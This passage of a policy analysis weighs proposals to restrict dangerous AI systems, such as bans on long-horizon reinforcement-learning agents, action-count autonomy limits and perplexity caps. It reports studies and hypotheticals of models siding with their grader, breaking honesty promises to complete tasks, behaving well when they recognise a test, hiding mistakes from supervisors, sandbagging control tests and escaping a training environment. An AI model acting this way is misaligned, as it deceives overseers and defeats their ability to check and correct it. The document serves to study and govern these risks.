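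Cohen described the assumptions behind a more technical version of this argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, gathers information when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and can experiment with its own inputs without giving up much. It also assumes that a successful takeover is possible and that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would count as success.

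That last assumption is the most doubtful. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, so intelligence alone does not make someone pursue a signal of success over success itself. Cohen thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce agents that would enter the machine, because it is designed to make them choose actions that maximise reward. He admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why people are different.

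Testing an agent would not easily show whether it was dangerous in this way. A fully realistic test would give the agent a real opportunity to take control, and the agent might succeed. A simulated test is safer, but an agent that recognised the simulation would gain by behaving well until its developer released it. Cohen expects that such simulations could fool agents for years, then fail once agents could recognise them. In his view, even hundreds of successful experiments on weaker agents would provide no evidence about stronger ones.

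### What the ban would cover

Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition does not mention misalignment. He accepts that some agents of this kind would be harmless, and that some could in theory be "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build those reliably. He would relax the ban if researchers learned how. Until then, the ban would be over-inclusive, and he doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous agents.

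The ban would apply to planning agents that are "dangerously capable", meaning that developers trained them with enough resources to potentially give them dangerous abilities. A regulator would not have to show that an agent had those abilities. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) notes that training compute is the only specific test of danger in the *Science* article. The proposal therefore uses the training objective as a proxy for disposition and training compute as a proxy for capability.

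Cohen and colleagues also propose that regulators prevent unlawful development through mandatory reporting, production controls and stringent controls on the resources needed to build a banned agent. To be useful, the reports would need to cover what the agent is rewarded for in training and how long its tasks last, as well as the number of computing operations used.

Cohen would exempt models trained only to imitate people. Such a model may do far more calculation to predict how a person would finish an essay than the person did to write it, but even a perfect prediction is only as good as the person's essay. He concedes that further training might redirect the model's hidden ability towards another goal. The exemption would therefore have to end when a developer started training the model for anything other than imitation.

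Cohen has also designed a reinforcement-learning agent that should be safe in principle. It works in a sealed room with one person and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends, so the agent has nothing to gain from events outside. Cohen thinks people could build this, but it would be inconvenient for any business that needs an agent to deal quickly with the outside world.

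### What o3 learned about its grader

The case for using training method as a proxy depends on whether training with rewards produces systems that pursue reward. A model could instead learn habits that earned reward, without any concept of reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. They then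 compared the two copies on ordinary coding tasks:

gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where R is the rate at which the model used double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. In early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it, so a model disposed to please users might follow the grader's preference as if it were theirs. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

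They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests the extra training did not simply make o3 more responsive to whatever it read.

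A further experiment gave the model a morally significant choice. The model had explicitly promised to be honest, and could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 in the later one. But the later version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The documents mainly made it honest when it believed that honesty would earn reward. An inspector who tested it where honesty seemed to be rewarded would have got a reassuring result.

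This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a disposition to follow the grader, which supports the most doubtful of Cohen's assumptions. It is much weaker evidence of a disposition to seize control of the reward, since breaking a promise to finish a coding task is very different from overpowering the people who run the grader. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

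The results create two problems for a legislature. Both versions of o3 came from the same training method, so a rule based only on whether a developer had used reinforcement learning would treat them alike. And Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of tasks, "not as a global binary trait". A law against it would therefore have to specify which tasks count, since a model might reason about graders when it writes code but try to please the user in conversation.

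### Why the same method can give different results

Part of the explanation is that training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If each behaviour spreads in proportion to the reward it earns, the average level of a trait z changes in one round by

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

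where w is the reward, w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. Those answers earn 0.8 on average and the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises by about 0.17, from 50% to 67%.

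In a small simulation, researchers kept the reward the same and changed only how an irrelevant trait was related to good answers. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If none of the possible answers showed the trait, training could not create it. An inspector who read only the reward rules could not have predicted these results.

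The variety of training tasks may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

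Training on varied tasks can favor reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work in only one task. As a hypothetical example, if a developer spends 10,000 rounds of training on one game, those rounds can strengthen a trick specific to that game as often as they strengthen the general habit. If the developer spreads the same rounds evenly over 1,000 games, each trick gets only ten rounds, but the general habit can still benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a forum post based on a toy mathematical model, similarly found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at the start.

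A regulator could check how varied the training tasks were by reading the list before training began. But restricting variety would be a poor choice, because developers need varied tasks to make a model broadly useful, and varied training is the usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin around during training would expose that mistake, but it would not expose a model that had worked out what the grader rewarded, because that model would collect the coin wherever it was.

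Other experiments give less support to the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect.

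A ban on reinforcement learning would also forbid training that may improve a model's disposition. In 2026, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of human correction, and the models did better on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model with only 100 steps of training, though the results on other models were much weaker. The gains are hard to interpret, however, because a model that had only learned what alignment graders reward would also score better.

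Chance also affects how a model turns out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same questions in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one was a party loyalist, and another announced that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong used two wordings to ask for the reward, but even the 30 runs that shared a wording produced different models. Commercial developers do not let models set their own rewards like this, so their results probably vary less.

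Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a training objective cannot fully determine what a model does, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its training data covers only some of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. They want a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems, because enough optimisation can make small gaps between the objective and what people intended disastrous, and nobody can predict when this will happen.

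Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to pursue its reward, while Maier and colleagues expect it to pursue something nobody can specify beforehand. Either argument could justify caution, but only Cohen's gives a strong reason to single out agents that earn rewards over long periods.

On present evidence, a system's training method gives some indication of its disposition, but not enough to justify a ban on its own. Suppose that reinforcement learning on long tasks raised the chance of dangerous misalignment from 1% to 5%. By the rule introduced earlier, a ban would then be justified if the harm from a misaligned system were 19 times the benefit from a harmless one, rather than 99 times. That would make a ban much easier to justify, but 95% of the banned systems would still be harmless.

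### Whether the ban covers current models

Today's leading models are trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, some of it on long tasks, so the exemption for pure imitators would not cover them. In his 2024 interview, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid". He counted them as reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose capabilities came from imitating human text. Models have relied much more on reinforcement learning since that interview, which took place six days before OpenAI released o1.

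It is usually clear whether such a model is "designed to produce plans." A company that trains an agent to break a software project into steps and finish it, for example, has designed it to plan. But *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* found that an agent trained without a built-in planning method had learned to form plans internally, and that these plans affected its actions. The developer of such an agent could truthfully say that nobody had designed it to plan, so a statute would work better if it referred to what the training rewards.

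The phrase "long time horizon" is harder to apply. An agent may take two hours and thousands of small steps to finish a project that would take an engineer a week. Cohen's argument depends on how far ahead the agent counts reward. If training scores the agent at the end of each two-hour project, the scoring gives it no reason to care about the following year. It might learn longer-term goals anyway, but the argument that it would try to take over is weaker than it would be for an agent rewarded on a company's profits over ten years.

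The capability threshold leaves even more room for disagreement. Cohen suggested that a safe level of training compute might be 10 to the power of "20 something", or perhaps "30 something". Depending on the number, the ban could cover every leading model or none. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described frontier systems as increasingly capable generalist agents that were rapidly developing long-term planning. In 2026, METR judged that the models it reviewed were still too limited to pose a high risk. Models trained to complete long projects seem to be the kind of system the ban targets, and their legal status would probably depend almost entirely on the threshold.

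Legislators could draw the line in several places.

| Rule | What it would ban | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning above the capability threshold | Nearly every advanced chatbot, including one trained only to be polite | A model trained to imitate the recorded work of a banned agent |
| No reward for the results of tasks longer than a set limit | Agents trained on long projects | An agent trained on short tasks, each scored by its value to a long project |
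| No more than a set share of training compute for reinforcement learning | Models that owe much of their ability to it | A huge model, for which a small share is still a large amount |

A limit on the length of rewarded tasks fits Cohen's argument best, because it targets the incentive to plan far ahead. Inspectors could check compliance by examining training code and records before a run began. They would also have to read the scoring rules, since a developer could reward a five-minute task according to its expected effect on next year's profits.

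A limit on the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning is easier to calculate but less sensible. A 10% limit would allow a developer to use 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in a run of 10^26, but would prevent a smaller developer from using 10^23 in a run of 5 × 10^23.

An exemption for imitators would also need to specify whom a model may imitate. Cohen's reasoning applies to models that imitate people, but a model trained on successful transcripts from a banned agent would technically be an imitator too, and might pick up the agent's habits along with its skills.

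Whether a model is an agent also depends on how people use it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* points out that a system can become an agent just because someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". For example, a program that predicts which trade an expert would make becomes an agent when someone connects it to a brokerage account, but a rule about training would not cover that change because the program's training stays the same.

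### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, who works at IBM Research in Tokyo, would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, regardless of how developers built them. Limits on training compute miss the computation an agent does while it runs. He argues that this runtime computation is hard to count because one run can reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use.

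An agent's actions are easier to count because its developer decides which ones it can take, such as searching the web, sending a message or running a tool. The developer can leave out obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and each remaining action should be harmless in normal circumstances. The danger comes from combining thousands or millions of these actions into an effective plan.

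In its simplest form, Osogami's rule would let agents take up to T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carried very low risk. An agent that had not finished after T actions would have to stop or continue under a person's supervision. Developers or deployers would tell the regulator which actions the agent could take, how many it could take alone, and what evidence showed that shorter sequences were safe.

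The rule does not require anyone to know the agent's goals. It also does not require anyone to identify dangerous states of the world, which earlier safety research often relied on. Identifying them is possible in a simple simulated game, but nobody can list every real-world state that might lead to a catastrophe. An agent's software can record its actions without such a list.

Collecting the evidence would be slow. An agent with 50 possible actions has about 10^17 possible sequences of ten actions, and allowing an eleventh multiplies that number by 50, so regulators would have to rely on a sample. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, it takes about 30,000 independent runs without a serious failure to show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. Raising the limit from 20 actions to 100, one action at a time, would take 80 rounds of testing and 2.4 million runs. Osogami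 intends his rule to slow the growth of autonomy, though a regulator might prefer larger steps.

The evidence also supports a longer limit only if risk rises gradually with the number of actions. An agent that needs 60 actions to copy itself to an outside computer may look harmless in every run of 59. This approach therefore still relies on predicting disposition from past behaviour, but it restricts what an agent can do before someone checks on it, even if the prediction is wrong.

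Much would depend on what counts as one action. If an agent writes a program and runs it, the log might show two actions while the program performs a million operations. Osogami suggests counting actions with real effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, but not internal steps such as generating each word. But he would let developers and deployers propose the definition, and they would have a commercial reason to choose large units. A regulator would need standard units to compare agents.

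Counting actions is harder for groups of agents. Ten agents that can each take 50 actions can take 500 together, so Osogami would apply the limit to the whole group's linked actions. That can work when one controller manages the agents, but he says there is currently no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

He also suggests that an agent could track its own actions and shut itself down at the limit. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a misaligned agent is the least likely to keep an honest count. A separate program that controlled the agent's access to its tools could count more reliably, and would stop passing on requests after the last permitted action.

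Even a perfect count of an agent's actions would be only a rough guide to danger. An agent that adjusts the temperature of a greenhouse may take thousands of harmless actions in a month, while an agent with access to a bank's payment system could do serious damage with one. Osogami accepts that longer sequences of actions are not always more dangerous and would set different limits for different types of agent, so a regulator would be judging what an agent is permitted to do as much as how autonomous it is.

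### Autonomy combined with other properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stricter rules for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he argues that the most acute risks come from all three together. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much harm. A very capable general system may be largely unable to act independently.

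Aguirre would start with liability, because legislators can change it faster than they can create a new regulator. Under his plan, a company that built or operated a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. In some cases, executives could be personally liable under criminal law. A company could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe enough.

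This puts the burden of proof on the developer and offers easier ways to meet it than proving that a model has good goals. A company could show that its system only reads medical scans, or that it cannot do anything without a person's approval. Aguirre hopes that companies would choose such designs and not build fully autonomous general systems until they could make them trustworthy.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. Aguirre says that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, and that licensing should follow. At the highest level, a developer would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before building a system. Courts could also halt dangerous work. As a backstop, he would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the main limit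 in MIRI's draft treaty. He would also cap the speed of that computation at 10^20 operations a second.

A rule based on Aguirre's three properties is less over-inclusive than one based on any single property, but each property needs its own boundary. A company could describe a general assistant as a collection of narrow tools, or call an agent passive because a person clicks "approve" once an hour. Aguirre acknowledges that strict definitions are difficult, so he relies on computing limits to block superintelligence and leaves the less certain cases to liability and licensing.

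### The model and the software around it

Autonomy depends partly on the model. To work alone for hours, a model has to keep track of a goal, notice mistakes and recover from them. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose to measure and control such properties directly, and treat them as separate from intelligence. If the method worked, a regulator could require a highly intelligent model to have little agency. The measurements would need to remain valid when the model recognised a test, and after a customer gave it new tools.

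The rest of an agent's autonomy comes from the software and permissions around the model. In a chat window, a model replies and then waits. A programmer can turn the same model into an agent, without further training, by writing a short program that sends each reply to a set of tools, returns the results to the model, and repeats. The programmer also decides whether the agent can spend money, change files or contact strangers.

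A ban on building autonomous models may miss the person who creates the autonomy. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that passes every test as a passive assistant, and a customer connects it to a payment system and lets it run for a month. The ban would not apply to the developer, who did not build a long-running agent, or to the customer, who did not build a model. The law could reach the customer only by regulating deployment, as Osogami's rule does, or by making everyone involved liable, as Aguirre's would.

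A regulator can change an agent's permissions much more easily than a model's disposition. It could require that an agent ask a person before each payment over £100, lose access to its tools after 50 actions, and never create accounts in its own name. An inspector could check these limits by examining the software that carries out the agent's requests and trying to exceed them. The agent might still be misaligned, but it would have fewer ways to act on its goals.

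Those limits last only while someone trustworthy controls the software. Anyone who stole the model, or downloaded it after its developer published it, could run it without them. Aguirre proposes building some controls into the chips, which could require new permission after a set amount of computation. This would limit how long a stolen model could run on those chips, but the thief could still give it a bank account in the meantime.

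## OpenAI's proposed limits on ability: restrictions that lift once safety is shown

Cohen and the MIRI treaty would relax their restrictions if researchers learned to build safe systems. OpenAI's leaders want to include that condition in the limit from the start. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

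Altman and Brockman would limit even well-behaved systems. They argue that even if alignment succeeds perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Evidence of good dispositions would therefore help a laboratory but might not be enough.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, though OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September,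 at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

### Measuring ability by prediction

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a unit for such limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

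perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next one 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the product of the two probabilities is still 1/16. If it gave every correct word 1/2, its perplexity would be 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity that a laboratory may reach.

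Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. OpenAI has published the loss for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to about 45%.

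*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability is about one half. He does not know what those capabilities will be. Nobody has predicted which abilities appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70, unlike a bridge's weight limit, would not correspond to any known danger.

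There may not be long to decide. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

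A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute. Perplexity measures the result of training, so more efficient training methods do not weaken the limit. However, an inspector cannot judge a training run from its plan alone. The laboratory can forecast the model's perplexity from smaller runs, and the inspector can watch it fall during training, but the final score cannot be measured until training ends.

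### What the score misses

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the trend for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The first problem arises because researchers measure perplexity after pre-training, so it does not reflect what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index was one example. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the losses behind that comparison and adds o3 to it.

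| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that required loss to stay above 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A ban based on capability needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss gives only a lower bound.

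Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If laboratories had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, the agreement might have allowed most of the progress that followed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that AI laws assumed larger pre-training runs would produce more advanced models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pre-training has since begun to improve quickly again, which makes the measure more useful now than it would have been a year ago.

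The measure is also unusually easy to game, because a laboratory would want a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter.

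A less obvious trick would work too. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 correct words a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 0.69. If the laboratory trains it to give just one of those words a probability of 10^(−100), the loss rises to

(999 × 0.693 + 230.3) / 1,000 ≈ 0.92.

The model has gone from Pachocki's danger zone to a worse score than GPT-4o, yet it is almost exactly as useful as before.

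Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability reappears. This would probably catch crude tricks, but auditors would find it harder to judge a laboratory that had switched to predicting several words at once, because the change might be a trick or a better way to train.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across laboratories, because models predict tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity for that word is 16. If another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both models found the word equally likely. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any limit. An auditor could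 fix this by calculating the score per letter, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared set of test documents.

### How the limit could make models worse

Kaplan's most important point for a ban on misaligned systems is that a laboratory barred from improving its pre-training can still improve its product with more reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, the stage in which o3 learned to side more with its grader. A proxy chosen to avoid judging dispositions could therefore steer developers towards the bad dispositions it was meant to guard against.

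Whether this would outweigh the benefit depends on H, the harm that a misaligned model could do, and p, the chance that a model is misaligned. Suppose that without a limit H would be 100 and p would be 2%, so the expected harm is 2. Under the limit, the laboratory builds a weaker model with heavier reinforcement learning. If H falls to 70 but p doubles to 4%, the expected harm rises to 2.8. If p rises only to 2.5%, the expected harm falls to 1.75. Nobody has measured the effect on p well enough to know which case is more realistic.

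The push toward reinforcement learning may be modest, since laboratories already do a great deal of it and would find it worthwhile with or without a limit on pre-training. Larsen and colleagues treat Kaplan's point as a reason to add further limits, and still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. But they find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

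Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the weaknesses of his own idea, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". According to Faisal, Kaplan prefers a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests come closest to what a ban on misaligned systems needs, though they still measure an ability rather than a disposition.

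Lifting a limit creates a further problem, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. While the limit holds, researchers keep finding better training methods that they cannot fully use. When it lifts, a laboratory can use two years of discoveries in its next training run. The resulting model might be far more capable than the models that provided the safety evidence for lifting the limit. Lifting the limit in small steps would reduce the problem, as would restricting research on training methods, though the MIRI draft shows how much harmless work such a restriction can cover.

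### Moving the burden of proof

OpenAI's plan would restrict any model whose abilities exceed the limit until the laboratory gave a good reason to lift the restriction. If the evidence were unclear, the restriction would stay. An ordinary ban on misaligned systems would instead require an authority to establish that a model was misaligned.

Suppose a fair-minded judge studies all the evidence on a model and puts the chance of dangerous misalignment at 10%. The government would lose if it had to show that misalignment is more likely than not, and the developer would lose if it had to show that the chance is below 1%. The two rules would give opposite results for every model between 1% and 50%, and most advanced models could easily fall in that range.

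Rearranging the earlier rule for when a ban pays shows where the line should be. With B again as the benefit lost by banning a harmless model, blocking a model is worthwhile if

p > B / (H + B).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the line is at 50%, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the line is at 1%. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, but is hard to justify for a system that could at worst send rude emails. OpenAI's plan roughly follows this reasoning by applying the condition only above a certain level of ability.

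Even when the developer has to show that a system is safe, someone still has to judge whether the evidence about its dispositions or safeguards is good enough, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

### One model under four rules

A hypothetical company wants to release a model more capable than any now on sale. In 3,000 test tasks, the model tried six times to hide a mistake from its supervisors, and in 400 of the tasks it wrote that it might be in a test. Auditors looked for a hidden goal and found none. An outside evaluator concludes that nobody can show whether the model is dangerously misaligned.

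Three proposals besides OpenAI's would treat this model quite differently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

In September 2026, American senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge the decision in federal court, and that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They had not published the bill's text.

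On October 16, Politico published the third, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Who must show what | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Supporters of superintelligence must win over scientists and the public | The authorities, if the model is a superintelligence |
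| OpenAI's limits | The laboratory must show adequate safeguards | The authorities, if the model is past the limit and someone independent decides |
| Senate draft | The government must judge the model unsafe, and the draft's burden in court is unknown | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | The company |

Under the October statement, the company's test results hardly matter. The prohibition covers development, so the company would already have broken it by training the model. Better results would not lift the prohibition, because the required scientific consensus must concern superintelligence as a whole. Even a model that every expert considered safe would remain banned if the public did not want it. However, the statement does not restrict a model that falls short of superintelligence.

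OpenAI's plan is less settled than the table suggests. Pachocki would lift the first limit when researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. If they had reached it, the company might be free to go ahead despite its mixed results, because the milestone concerns the field's general ability to monitor models, not this model's record. Altman and Brockman's wording seems stricter because it requires proof of sufficient safeguards. But if each laboratory judged its own safeguards, this company would probably approve its own.

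The Senate draft gives the government a practical advantage by letting it act first, since the model stays off the market during any court case. American courts usually ask whether an agency had reasonable grounds for a finding of fact, not whether they would have reached the same finding. Six attempts to hide a mistake might well be reasonable grounds. If the final text made the government prove its case afresh in court, the company would probably win. The company could also release the model if officials did nothing, because the draft makes it legal until they block it, but under the approval rule in the Sanders and Casar bill, inaction would keep the model off the market.

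Anthropic's draft is the easiest for the company. The government cannot show that a catastrophe is likely, let alone imminent, and the worst dispositions might stay hidden until long after release. Anthropic's later proposals go further. In November, its chief executive published an outline for legislation that would embed outside evaluators in AI companies and limit how fast AI may improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

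### If the condition can never be met

The obvious objection to OpenAI's approach is that it may be a permanent ban in practice. If no method can show that a powerful model has good dispositions, no laboratory can honestly meet a condition that requires showing this. Legislators might then have banned superintelligence without admitting it, and the public would lose any benefits it could have brought. Pachocki himself expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested, so the evidence would weaken as laboratories' need for it grew.

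Westover, of the AI Futures Project, accepts the premise but thinks auditors would probably approve dangerous models under such a rule. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He lists a pause that lasts too long as a possible but lesser problem.

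Repeated applications would make false approvals more likely. If auditors wrongly approved a dangerous model 10% of the time and their decisions were independent, a laboratory that kept revising its argument and applied ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one approval. Real decisions would not be independent, since auditors remember why they refused last time, but a laboratory can also learn what auditors want to read and improve its argument while leaving the model unchanged.

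One reply to the objection is that a laboratory could submit a safety case instead of proving with certainty that its system is safe. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required offshore oil operators to prepare safety cases since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operators identify the ways a platform could explode and show that their precautions make each one unlikely, though they cannot prove that it will never happen.

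Westover argues that this comparison is too favorable to AI, because engineers understand how gas leaks and fires spread, but nobody has a similar understanding of how a model might escape control. This is a strong argument against a safety case that rests on a model's good character, but a weaker one against a case that rests on limited access, for example by showing that a model that reads hospital scans has no connection to anything else.

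Regulators can also judge safeguards separately from dispositions. They can assume that the model is misaligned and will try to do harm, then ask whether the laboratory's safeguards would stop it. Testers instruct a model to sabotage a project or copy itself elsewhere, then count how often it succeeds. If safeguards stopped all 3,000 independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.1%, by the same calculation as for clean test records.

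Evaluation awareness matters less here, because the testers want the model to misbehave and don't mind if it knows why. A misaligned model could still deliberately make weak attempts, so testers should also use attacks designed by people and by other models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a related measure of how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. Testing of this kind is probably the best way to meet a condition like OpenAI's in the near future. It gets harder as models become more capable, and it might not work at all for a system vastly beyond human understanding, which is why Altman and Brockman propose limits.

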